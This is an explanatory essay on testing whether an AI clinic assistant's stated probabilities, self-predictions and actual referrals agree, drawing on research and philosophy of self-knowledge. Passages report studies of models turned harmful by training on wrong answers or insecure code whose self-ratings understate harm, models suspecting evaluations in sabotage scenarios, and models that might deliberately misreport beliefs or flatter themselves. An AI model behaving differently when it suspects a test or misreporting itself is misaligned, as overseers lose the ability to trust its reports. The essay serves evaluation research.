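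Researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained them further on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. The average self-rating, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the corrective training.

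The self-ratings became less reliable after the corrective training. In the trivia experiment, measured harm fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The largest model had mostly recovered, with measured harm of 0.18, but the two smaller ones still averaged about 0.55. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have thought them much safer than they were. Some of the difference may arise because measured harm was based on the worst of ten responses to each prompt, whereas a self-rating might describe typical behavior.

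The self-ratings could also be examples of the behavior they are supposed to describe. A model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly might call itself harmful because that seems like the wrong answer. This tendency would not easily explain why the models trained on insecure code also rated themselves as more harmful, at 0.36. But Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that harmful training may teach a model to describe itself as harmful without introspection. A prediction about a particular response would be easier to check than a rating on a scale from good to evil.

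### Training the clinic's assistant

If the clinic wants to train its assistant before testing it, it should first record the untrained assistant's self-predictions and choices. After training, it should rerun both the original and the edited charts, because the assistant's choice on either may have changed, which would change the correct prediction. Suppose the assistant referred patients at a creatinine of 1.2 or higher before training and refers them at 1.1 or higher afterward. If it predicts that it would refer a patient with a value of 1.15, its prediction has followed its behavior, but if it predicts that it would decline, it is repeating its old record.

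A penalty for drift can keep the assistant's decisions close to those of the version already in use. Karvonen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B and kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged, but its predictions did not improve. Without such a penalty, the trained assistant may behave slightly differently from the one used with patients, so its accuracy in predicting itself would be weak evidence about the original.

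The training cases need to include many edits that change the decision and many that don't. Guo and colleagues warn that a model trained on cases that nearly all have the same outcome will learn to predict that outcome every time. The clinic could train on changes to blood values and test on charts where a nurse has added a remark or a family history is missing. It could also test on a different decision, such as whether to send a patient with chest pain to the hospital. Randomly dividing the kidney charts into training and test sets would be a weaker check, because the assistant could succeed on both by learning one rule about creatinine.

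Besides the near-twin and the other company's model, the outsiders should include a forecaster trained only to predict the assistant, which would show how well the assistant's recorded behavior predicts what it does. All the outsiders should be trained on the same number of cases, recorded after the assistant's own training. Otherwise the assistant could predict itself more accurately than they do just because they were trained on the behavior of an earlier version.

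## Checking predictions against stated probabilities and real choices

The assistant may be basing its referrals only on the warning flags on lab values, even if it predicts those referrals better than any outsider. To find out whether its referrals depend on how likely it thinks disease is, the tester also has to ask for that probability.

### Three measurements in three contexts

For each edited chart, the tester collects three measurements:

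1. Stated probability. The tester shows the assistant the edited chart and asks how likely the patient is to have chronic kidney disease.
2. Self-prediction. The tester shows it the original chart, describes the edit and the cost of each error, and asks whether it would refer the patient.
3. Actual choice. The tester gives it the edited chart and the costs, and it decides.

Each measurement needs a fresh context, because an assistant that has just written "45 percent" can see that this is above the threshold and refer the patient just to be consistent. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* shows how large this effect can be. Four models had to diagnose each patient as ill or healthy, or defer. The researchers worked out which relative penalties best explained each model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated separately. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the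 best-fitting penalties accounted for 75 percent of decisions. The researchers then added the model's own stated probability to the prompt and refitted the penalties, which now accounted for 100 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 73 to 95 percent. Seeing the number also made the models more willing to commit to a diagnosis.

### Four patterns

Suppose the clinic tells the assistant that a missed case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, which puts the threshold for referral at 33 percent. The tester raises the woman's creatinine from 0.9 to 1.8. A stated probability above 33 percent counts as favoring referral, so each of the three measurements is either "refer" or "decline". Either all three match or one differs from the other two, which gives four patterns. The table gives an invented example of each.

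| Pattern | Stated probability | Self-prediction | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45% | Refer | Refer |
| Prediction fits the stated probability but not the action | 45% | Refer | Decline |
| Prediction fits the action but not the stated probability | 20% | Refer | Refer |
| Stated probability fits the action but the prediction is wrong | 45% | Decline | Refer |

If the stated probability, the predictions and the referrals all agree, a single credence could explain them. But agreement on one chart is weak evidence, since almost any assistant would give consistent answers about a creatinine of 6.0. The evidence is much stronger if the three change together. As the tester raises creatinine in small steps, the stated probability might cross 33 percent at 1.5, with the predictions and referrals also changing there. If the tester then makes a miss four times as bad as a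 needless referral, the predictions and referrals should both change at a lower creatinine, where the stated probability crosses 20 percent.

If the assistant says 45 percent, predicts a referral and then declines, its statements are consistent with each other but not with its behavior. It may have predicted a referral only because the instructions require one when the probability is above 33 percent. To check, the tester can vary the penalties for wrong decisions, which changes the threshold. If the predictions always switch where the stated probability crosses the new threshold, and the referrals switch somewhere else, the assistant is predicting what it ought to do. A clinic should worry about this pattern most, because the assistant's account of itself would sound entirely reasonable.

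An assistant that states a 20 percent probability, predicts a referral and then refers knows something about its own behavior, but the stated probability doesn't explain the referral. The assistant may be following the warning flag. It may be more cautious than its instructions, since referring at 20 percent makes sense if a miss is at least four times as bad as an unnecessary test. Or its real estimate may be higher than the one it states. Varying the evidence and the payoffs independently also helps distinguish the first two explanations, because a cautious assistant responds to changes in the payoffs and one that only follows the flag doesn't.

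An assistant might state a probability of 45 percent, predict that it would decline to make a referral, and then make one. It may have a belief that guides its choices even though it cannot predict them. Its training may have taught it to describe itself as leaving such decisions to doctors. A tester who asked only for self-predictions might wrongly conclude that no belief guided the assistant's choices.

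Random variation can produce any of these mismatches. Suppose each measurement independently favors referral in 80 percent of runs. With one reading of each, all three agree with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52 percent. Each possible mismatch occurs 16 percent of the time, although nothing is wrong with the assistant. The tester must therefore repeat all three measurements, not just the actual choice, and compare the most common answers or the average rates.

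### Partial precedents

This three-way comparison is an illustration. No published study appears to have used it in full, but several have come close.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* also asked its models how heavily they would weigh each kind of error. Together with a stated probability, those weights imply a choice for each patient. The implied choices matched between 24 and 60 percent of the models' decisions, while weights fitted to the decisions matched between 61 and 82 percent. The fitted weights had an advantage because the researchers had chosen them to match. But that can't explain the result for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Its general description of how it weighs errors matched only 24 percent of its decisions, while picking one of the three actions at random would have matched 33 percent. The study didn't test whether a model that describes its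 weights badly might still predict its choices well.

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had models play characters who decide how much of $10 to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner may return some of it. The models first estimated how a character's traits, such as age or openness, would affect the amount. For a typical trait, the rank correlation between these estimates and the amounts they later sent was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The models also forecast a character's moves over several rounds, and their forecasts tended to be less accurate further ahead. But these beliefs were about how the characters would behave, so they were close to being predictions themselves. The study did not test beliefs about a fact of the world on which the best choice depends,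 such as whether someone has kidney disease.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared a model's choices with the choice probabilities it gave when asked. The two produced markedly different demand curves.

### What a stated probability should explain

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* studies the link between stated probabilities and actions more rigorously. It derives two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is the belief behind an agent's choices. Let θ be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, let p be the stated probability, and let a be the action.

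The first condition is that, given the stated probability, the action carries no further information about the truth:

a ⊥ θ | p, or equivalently P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Suppose the assistant states 30 percent for 200 patients, refers 100 of them and declines the other 100. If 45 of the referred patients have the disease and only 15 of the others do, the assistant used information in the charts that its stated probability left out. The condition doesn't require the stated probabilities to be accurate. If 20 patients in each group had the disease, the assistant would pass, even though it had overestimated the risk.

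The second condition is that choices shift steadily toward referral as the stated probability rises:

if p < p′, then P(refer | p) ≤ P(refer | p′)

When there are more than two actions, each has a value d, which is how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if they are healthy. The average d of the chosen actions must never fall as p rises.

The tester doesn't need to know the assistant's preferences to check either condition. A cautious assistant and a reluctant one start referring at different probabilities, but a higher probability should make both more likely to refer. The conditions also allow for some randomness in the choices. If both conditions hold, the data are indistinguishable from those of a roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief.

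Passing does not prove that the model holds the belief. An assistant that stated random numbers and acted at random would meet the first condition, so the tester also has to check that choices change with the stated probability. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

The researchers tested two versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four areas, which were heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate contexts. All 16 combinations of model and area failed the first condition. To see how much the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by 15 percent for Llama and by about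 5 or 6 percent for the others. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16 percent, and smallest for fever, at 2 percent.

The models did better on the second condition. Choices rose clearly with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were consistent with choices never moving in the wrong direction, and only Llama on fever showed a clear violation. The stated probabilities of the stronger models therefore left out some, but not much, of what guided their decisions.

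The study also checked whether stated probabilities were consistent across different observations. Before a patient's urine test comes back, the assistant's probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would state after each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. All the models had sizable errors on tests of this kind, and models that did well on the two conditions didn't necessarily do well here. A tester who edits charts could run the same check with little extra effort.

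The study didn't ask for self-predictions, but a tester could add them to the first condition and compare charts with the same stated probability. If the assistant refers more often when it predicted that it would, the prediction contains something about the choice that the stated probability doesn't, such as a preference or a rule about warning flags.

### One hidden number per case

Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's belief about each case, a single hidden number, from sixteen answers rather than treating any one answer as the belief. They used 500 cases each from kidney screening, the game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Three of the answers were probabilities, given as a number, a range, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One had no stated costs, and the rest used four probability thresholds, four pairs of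 error costs and four bets.

In their formula, the hidden number z determines the chance of a "yes" to each decision:

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

where α and β are constants for that decision. The model is equally likely to say yes or no at some value of z, which α and β together determine, and β sets how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose the assistant's switching point is 33 percent and β is 4. It then refers a patient with a z of 0.45 about 88 percent of the time, and one with a z of 0.20 about 6 percent of the time. Stated probabilities scatter around z itself, which is what lets z be read as a probability.

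One number, z, accounted for about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in capable models' answers. It also predicted their answers to kinds of question that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula, and their answers in an area they had left out. These predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Simply asking the best models for a probability also measured z well. That one answer provided more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all their answers together.

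The weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, had fitted switching points that shifted with the wording of the payoffs and were further from the instructed thresholds than those of GPT-5.6 Terra. Yet within each kind of question, the weaker models' choices rose with z. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may have degrees of belief that it doesn't hold as probabilities. An assistant like this could state a probability of 25 percent for a patient and refer her when the threshold is 33 percent, but still rank all patients in the same order in its statements and its referrals. A tester should therefore check whether the three measurements rank the charts in the same order, as well as whether they fall on the same side of the threshold.

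Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's stated probabilities generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they came from different runs. Each run may therefore reach its own belief about the patient. If the tester takes the three measurements from separate runs with fresh contexts, the measurements can disagree even though each run is consistent.

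The assistant could instead reason about the edited chart once, without naming a probability or a decision, and then answer each question in a separate copy of that context. The copies would share a belief, but none would contain another's answer. However, the self-prediction would be easier, because the reasoning may already lean toward a referral. Taking the measurements with and without the shared reasoning would show how much it helps. Smolin and Wilder's results can't show this, because they didn't ask for self-predictions either.

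### When the costs change the belief

An assistant that states 45 percent and then declines at a threshold of 33 percent may be acting against its belief, or its belief may have changed when it read about the costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separate these two failures. They asked six small models for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a fresh context, they added the costs and asked for a probability and a decision together.

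Both failures were common. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. The probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 points when costs were introduced, more than random variation would produce. Written reasoning made the larger models' decisions much more consistent, and error rates fell to between 5 and 8 percent for three of them.

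To allow for random variation, Yamin and colleagues calculated how far apart the two probabilities would be on average if the belief had not changed:

floor = √(2/π) × √(s₁² + s₂²/5)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the probabilities stated alongside decisions, and s₂ is the standard deviation of the probabilities stated without costs, five of which they averaged. If both are 10 points, the floor is about 9 points. An average difference of 20 points would then mean an excess of √(20² − 9²), or about 18. On the kidney charts, a tester who finds a mismatch can state the costs and ask for the probability again. If it has fallen from 45 to 25 percent, the decision to decline follows from the new figure.

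The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and take the action those probabilities implied. This greatly reduced both failures, even on subjects left out of the training. But when the payoffs were described in an entirely unfamiliar way, models trained to answer without reasoning still contradicted themselves 16 to 43 percent of the time. So a model's words and actions can agree because it has practiced a particular kind of question. Testers should describe some payoffs in a form the model is unlikely to have seen, such as insurance against a missed case.

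### Agents that act against what they report

A model's stated probability may also poorly reflect what it has worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. They trained simple classifiers to read the hidden fact from the model's internal activity. In four of five tasks, the classifiers were more accurate than the model's own answers. Acting optimally on the classifiers' outputs would have earned more in about 95 percent of games.

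The researchers trained the classifiers on the correct answers, so the classifiers found the most accurate information available inside the models, whether or not the models used it. The result therefore doesn't show that the models believed one thing and said another. But the assistant's referrals could similarly differ from its stated probability because they draw on information that the statement misses.

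The clearest cases of a model acting against its own report come from an agent in a maze. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) had gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They examined three moves in which it walked into a wall. When they asked it separately about the same position, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked.

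There were only three cases, and the model chose its moves with some randomness, so these could be occasional slips. The separate question may also have led the model to account for a wall it had missed. The researchers asked what would happen after each move, but not which move the model would choose. If the model had predicted that it would go around the wall, the prediction would have matched its stated belief but not its action. It would have correctly predicted its own mistake if it had said that it would walk into the wall.

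Okcu and colleagues also measured the gap over 3,194 moves. They estimated the model's belief about its situation from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the value lost by not taking the best move under that belief:

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move taken)

If moving right had an expected value of 0.9 and the model moved left, worth 0.4, the gap would be 0.5. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it reasoned. Better knowledge of the maze doesn't explain the improvement, because the estimated belief became less precise after reasoning. Both averages depend on a rough estimate of what the model valued. After reasoning, that estimate predicted only 45 percent of new moves, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so errors in it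 may account for some of the gap.

The reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers gave the model reasoning copied from a different position, it mostly favored the move that went with that reasoning. Adding one sentence in favor of the model's second choice changed its preferred move in every case where it had been less than 70 percent sure, and in 62.5 percent of cases where it had been at least 95 percent sure. The model's preferred move changed 682 times as it reasoned, but the accuracy of its reports about the maze changed at only 14 of those points. So a tester can't assume that a change in an agent's choice reflects a change in its beliefs about the world.

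### Trying the test on a known belief

It is hard to tell whether the three-way comparison gives the right answer, because nobody knows in advance what the assistant believes. A tester could train a belief into a model and see whether the comparison detects it.

The clinic might invent a blood pressure drug and train three copies of its assistant. The first is trained on many documents reporting that the drug damages the kidneys, the second only to state higher probabilities for patients who take the drug, and the third only to refer those patients. The tester then adds the drug to a set of charts. The first copy's stated probabilities and referrals should both rise, and its referrals should still depend on the costs. The second copy's stated probabilities should rise while its referrals stay the same. The third should refer patients who take the drug at any cost ratio, with no change in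 the probabilities it states. If the test can't distinguish these copies, its results on ordinary charts are weak evidence of what the assistant believes.

But training a model to say something can also change what it believes. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves, such as that they were incapable or lovable. They then gave it a questionnaire in which each question had six possible answers, one for each belief. On kinds of question unlike those in training, such as how the model explained events, the models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

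On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions also said "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained on the "capable" ones. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing. Training on neutral replies did not produce the shift on the questionnaire, and a general move toward negative or positive answers explained only part of it.

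The clinic's copy that was trained only to state higher probabilities might therefore also start to refer more patients. The tester would have to confirm that its referrals hadn't changed before using it as an example of a model that says something it doesn't believe. Training can also have unintended effects. Models trained on the belief that they were unlovable shifted more toward "worthless" than toward "unlovable", and their judgments about other people changed along with their judgments about themselves.

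Wu and colleagues' models would suit the three-way test, although the researchers didn't ask them for stated probabilities or predictions. A tester could ask a model how likely it is to know the answer to a question and whether it would answer or say "I don't know", then ask the question. If training had made the model believe it was incapable, all three responses should change.

### The belief that "this is an evaluation"

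Developers especially want to know whether a model believes it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could be dangerous in ordinary use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, studied this at the UK AI Security Institute with four models from 2025. In simulated coding sessions, each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36 percent of cases when it reasoned and 27 percent when it didn't. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17 percent of cases when it reasoned and 13 percent when it didn't.

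A model can suspect a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so they also showed the models finished sessions and asked whether each was an evaluation. However, users with real work seldom ask an assistant whether they are testing it, so the question itself may create the suspicion it is meant to measure.

Souly and colleagues also put the same question to the models about records of real work, which shows how often a model wrongly answers "evaluation". Suppose the clinic's assistant says there is a 60 percent chance of a test when it sees real patients' charts, and 75 percent when it sees invented ones. Asking the question may have raised both figures, so comparing them is more informative than looking at the 75 percent alone. The odds are 1.5 for the real charts and 3 for the invented ones, so the assistant still gives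 the invented charts twice the odds of being a test.

The tester also has to separate a model's suspicion of the task from its suspicion of the surroundings. Souly and colleagues did this by summarizing real coding tasks and running them again in their simulation. Even the best model was only 62 percent accurate at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models recognized the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the work was unusually sensitive. With the clinic's charts, the tester could replace an obviously made-up name without changing the case, or make the case less dramatic and leave the name alone.

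Finding a choice that reveals the belief is harder. A well-behaved assistant should refer the same patients whether or not it suspects a test, so the tester couldn't infer its suspicion from its referrals. In the coding sessions, the researchers found no sabotage by any model, so there were no differences in sabotage for a belief to explain. The tester needs a decision that reasonably depends on whether the patient is real, such as whether to page a doctor who is busy with other patients. If editing the chart to look invented makes the assistant page the doctor less often and state a higher probability of a test, the two measurements support each other.

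The tester can then get the self-prediction in a third context by asking whether the assistant would page the doctor if the chart contained the made-up name. This wording doesn't mention a test. Asking "What would you do if you thought this was real?" is much riskier, because it tells the assistant what the tester is interested in and suggests which answer would look good. The tester should take the actual choices from runs that contain no questions of either kind.

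These precautions work for kidney charts because the clinic has plenty of real ones. For a scenario such as sabotaging safety research, there may be no real records to compare with. A tester could then measure how an edit changes the model's stated suspicion, but not how much of that suspicion came from being asked.

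## What an accurate self-prediction says about self-knowledge

Suppose the clinic's assistant predicts its own referrals better than any outsider does, and its predictions fit both its stated probabilities and its choices. Whether it knows its own mind still depends on what such knowledge involves. Philosophers disagree about how people know their own minds, and their main accounts have different consequences for the test.

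### Looking inward

David Armstrong and William Lycan defended inner-sense views, on which people know their mental states through a mechanism that monitors those states, much as eyesight monitors the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes a simple version by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich. When a person believes that it is raining, the mechanism copies the belief, adds "I believe that" to the front and stores the result as a new belief.

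On this view, the belief and the report are separate, so an assistant with a faulty monitor, or none, could still have a belief about the woman's kidneys that guides its referrals. Failing a self-prediction test therefore wouldn't show that a model has no beliefs. Sydney Shoemaker objected that no rational creature could be "self-blind" in this way, because it would make irrational judgments such as "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is". A language model might avoid such sentences just because they are rare in its training text, so their absence wouldn't show that it can detect its beliefs.

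Monitoring alone also can't produce a counterfactual prediction. Philosophers usually restrict introspection to current or very recent mental states. A voter can't know through introspection that they will feel depressed if their candidate loses. An assistant reading a chart with a creatinine of 0.9 has no credence yet about a chart with 1.3. At best, it could detect that its present credence is 8 percent, calculate that the higher value multiplies the odds by four, and conclude that its credence would be about 26 percent, well above the 10 percent threshold. Only the first step would be introspection, and an arithmetic mistake could make the prediction wrong even if the monitor worked perfectly.

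It is also hard to show that a model monitors its own internal activity. The text in its context determines that activity, so an outsider with enough skill could in principle work out from the text whatever a monitor would detect. To distinguish monitoring from inference based on the text, the tester has to change the activity without changing the text, as Lindsey did by injecting concepts. In the clinic, the tester could strengthen the internal pattern that represents kidney disease while the assistant reads an unchanged chart, and see whether it predicts more referrals. But an assistant that simulated its own choice would also predict more referrals, because the stronger pattern would affect the simulation. This is why *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires more than privileged access.

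### Treating oneself like anyone else

Gilbert Ryle thought that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others, but with more evidence, because they are always present and can "eavesdrop" on their own silent monologues. Peter Carruthers argues that people interpret themselves with the same mental system they use to interpret others, and that it evolved for interpreting others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Krista Lawlor, in which a woman beside her son's crib catches herself thinking "have another". To find out whether she wants another child, she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she does.

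If self-knowledge works this way, general knowledge of AI models is a legitimate source of it. The assistant might reason that it is a medical AI system and that such systems nearly always refer patients with a creatinine of 4.0. It would then know that it would refer the woman, just as a driver can know that he will stop at the next red light because drivers generally do. Blandfort and Pawar found that models did no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. This would be evidence that models have no special method of knowing themselves, but not that they lack self-knowledge.

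The general knowledge still has to be true of this assistant, which may start referring patients at a higher or lower creatinine than most medical systems do. People can correct for their own peculiarities because they remember what they have done, but a language model in a fresh context has no such memory. Someone who accepts the inferential view therefore has a reason to show the assistant a summary of its past referrals before asking for a prediction. Using the summary would be an ordinary way to learn about oneself, but a good score would then not be evidence of privileged access.

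If people use the same method to understand themselves and others, they should make similar mistakes about both. Alison Gopnik found this pattern in children, who start to recognize their own past false beliefs at about the same age as they recognize other people's, even when the experimenter had tricked them only moments before. A tester could have the assistant predict its own choices and another model's, then compare which edits it gets wrong for each. Matching mistakes would fit the inferential view, but they could also arise if the assistant predicted the other model by working out what it would do itself.

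### Looking at the patient

Gareth Evans pointed out that someone who is asked whether they think there will be a third world war doesn't examine their own mind. They think about world politics. Philosophers call this transparency, because the person looks through the belief to the part of the world that it is about. Alex Byrne turned the idea into a rule:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

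Following the rule always gives a true result, because nobody can reason from p as a premise without believing it. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the woman has kidney disease, and therefore reports that it believes this, its report of its own belief is still true. The rule doesn't work for finding out what others believe, since a fact about the woman's kidneys doesn't reveal what her doctor believes.

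Self-simulation resembles this, because the assistant thinks about the patient's kidneys and not about itself.

But Byrne's rule is for present beliefs, and Markos Valaris objects that it breaks down under a supposition. If we suppose that the woman has kidney disease, it doesn't follow that the assistant would believe she has it. This suggests adding a question to the test: "Suppose this woman had kidney disease but her chart were exactly the same. Would you have referred her?" The right answer is no, because the assistant declined to refer her in 27 of 30 runs on that chart. An assistant that only thinks about a woman with kidney disease will say yes. To answer correctly, it has to separate what is true of the patient from what it could have learned from her chart.

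Nishi Shah and David Velleman raise the further difficulty that considering whether p is true can create a belief instead of revealing an existing one. If the assistant declines to refer the woman after a quick look at her chart and the tester then asks how likely disease is, the assistant may study the chart again and form a new opinion. The probability it states would be sincere but wouldn't explain its earlier choice.

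An answer reached this way is poor evidence of introspection, because the assistant doesn't have to represent any of its own states. It can still be good evidence about belief, because it comes from the same assessment of the chart that would guide the choice. If the assistant learned that a blood pressure drug damages the kidneys, its referrals and its predictions would change together, even though it had learned nothing about itself. An assistant that predicted itself only from its past record would keep giving the old answer until that record reflected the new referrals. Guo and colleagues found that a trained model's predictions mostly followed its changed behavior, which fits the transparent route better than prediction from a past record.

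But these predictions are not independent evidence of what the assistant believes. If a warning flag determines the assistant's choice, it will also determine the prediction, and neither will depend on a credence about disease. The tester still has to vary the stakes and add unrelated evidence to find out what the assessment consists of.

### Deciding and predicting

The assistant would also make the decision by thinking about the patient and arriving at "refer", so its answer may be a decision rather than a prediction. For example, "I am going to fail this exam" could express a prediction by a student who hasn't studied or a decision by one who plans to fail on purpose. Anscombe (1957) argued in *Intention* that the difference lies in how the speaker would justify the statement. The unprepared student would give evidence that failure is likely, and the other would give reasons to fail. Hieronymi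 (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, similarly distinguishes asking whether you will lose a match from asking whether to lose it.

Whether the assistant is predicting its action or stating a resolution affects what counts as a mistake. Anscombe imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his own list says butter, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. Suppose the assistant says that it would refer the woman at 1.3 and then declines to. If it was predicting, it was wrong about itself, but if it was stating a resolution, it failed to act on it. The test scores both as wrong predictions.

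Richard Moran argues that people normally answer "What am I going to do?" by deciding what to do, and that something has gone wrong when they treat it purely as a question of evidence. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who predicts that he will gamble away a windfall. The friend agrees there are better uses for the money, but insists that he is only predicting and anyone who knows him would predict the same. He seems to be avoiding responsibility for his own conduct.

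Yet a tester wants this attitude from the assistant, because the tester is trying to find out what it will do, including things it thinks it shouldn't. If the tester asks whether it would ever ignore a worrying lab value, the assistant may resolve not to and answer no. That may be one reason models give flattering answers about themselves.

Asking for a rate helps distinguish a prediction from a decision, because someone who has resolved to refer the woman has no reason to say they will refer her in 80 runs out of 100. The assistant's written reasoning can also help. "A creatinine of 1.3 suggests weaker kidneys" is a reason to refer her, while "I usually refer patients with flagged values" is evidence about the assistant. But a person who knows which facts will convince them can use those facts to predict their choice as well as to make it, and Hieronymi grants that someone who tries to predict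 in this way may end up deciding. Reasoning that mentions only the patient therefore doesn't rule out that the assistant was predicting.

### Whether one can predict a choice while making it

Some decision theorists think that a person who is deliberating can't also assign probabilities to what they will choose. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends this claim with an argument about bets. Applied to the clinic, it goes as follows:

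1. The assistant prefers referring the woman to declining. Someone offers it a bet that pays $10 if it refers her.
2. The assistant controls the referral, so it can buy the bet and refer her. It loses nothing by this at any price up to $10.
3. If the highest price it would pay measures its probability of referring her, that probability is 10/10, or 1.
4. If it is certain to refer her, declining is no longer a real option, and there is nothing left to decide.

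Levi concludes that rational agents shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between, at least not the kind of probabilities they use to evaluate bets.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that the assistant is willing to buy the bet and refer the woman, but not necessarily to buy the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she isn't sure she will change lanes. Similarly, an assistant with any doubt about whether it would refer the woman shouldn't pay $10 for a chance to get $10 back. Betting on one's own action also creates a new reason to take it. Rabinowicz concludes that such bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities, not that the probabilities don't exist. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, likewise blames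 a flawed model of how to measure belief.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the claim. He objects, among other things, that people usually have more evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, so it would be odd if only onlookers could assign probabilities to them. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that a person who is still deciding is like a navigation system recalculating a route. The old route no longer counts, and the system doesn't have a new one yet.

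Levi's claim covers only the choice that an agent is making at the moment, so the dispute poses a limited threat to self-prediction. He accepts that people can predict their choices when they aren't deliberating. A question about a chart with a different lab value doesn't have to make a model deliberate, but the model may treat it as a request to decide. Liu and Price describe a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If the owner asks whether he expects to order toast today, the guest will probably decide again. A tester can avoid this by asking about a choice that is already over: "Another copy of you read this chart with a creatinine of 1.3. What did it decide?"

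Fresh contexts also make one of Rabinowicz's thought experiments possible. He imagines an agent who forgets a bet as soon as they have made it, so that the bet can't influence a later action. He treats this as pure fiction for people. A tester can get the same effect with a language model by offering a bet on the referral in one context and presenting the chart in another that doesn't mention the bet. The price the model accepts is then a second measure of how likely it thinks it is to refer the woman, as long as it understands that the copy making the decision won't know about the bet.

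### Predictions that make themselves true

Victoria McGeer compares a person who describes themselves to the driver of a car. A passenger can only observe where the car is going, but the driver can say where it is going and then take it there. Someone who announces that they are a committed vegetarian gives others expectations to hold them to, which helps make the announcement true.

Steven Sherman measured the effect of such predictions in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980). A caller asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. About 48 percent predicted that they would. When someone did ask a few days later, 31 percent of the residents who had made predictions agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had not. A tester who looked only at the residents who had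 made predictions would have found an overestimate of 17 points, rather than the 44-point gap between the predictions and what people did without predicting first.

The self-prediction test removes this influence by using a fresh context. The tester can also measure how strong the influence would have been. Suppose the assistant refers the woman at 1.1 in 12 of 30 fresh runs, but in 27 of 30 when its own earlier "yes, I would refer her" appears above the chart. In that case the prediction has a large effect on the choice, and any score from a shared context would be far too high.

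Separate contexts don't remove the problem entirely, because the model may make the same decision in both. For example, it may decide to refer the woman when the tester asks about the edited chart, and decide the same thing again when it reads that chart. The prediction doesn't cause the choice, but the two match because the model decides consistently, not because it has learned how it behaves. An AI agent that keeps notes between sessions may also read its earlier prediction, and a developer may later train the model on transcripts that contain it.

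Consistent decisions are useful to a clinic, but the consistency doesn't extend to influences the assistant would reject if it noticed them. Suppose a billing clerk's remark that the woman looks ill raises referrals by 30 points. An assistant that answers by making a resolution will say it would ignore the clerk. If it correctly predicts that the remark would sway it, it can't be reporting a resolution, because it wouldn't resolve to be swayed by the clerk. Correct predictions about edits like this one are therefore the best evidence that a model knows how it behaves.

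### How well people explain and predict themselves

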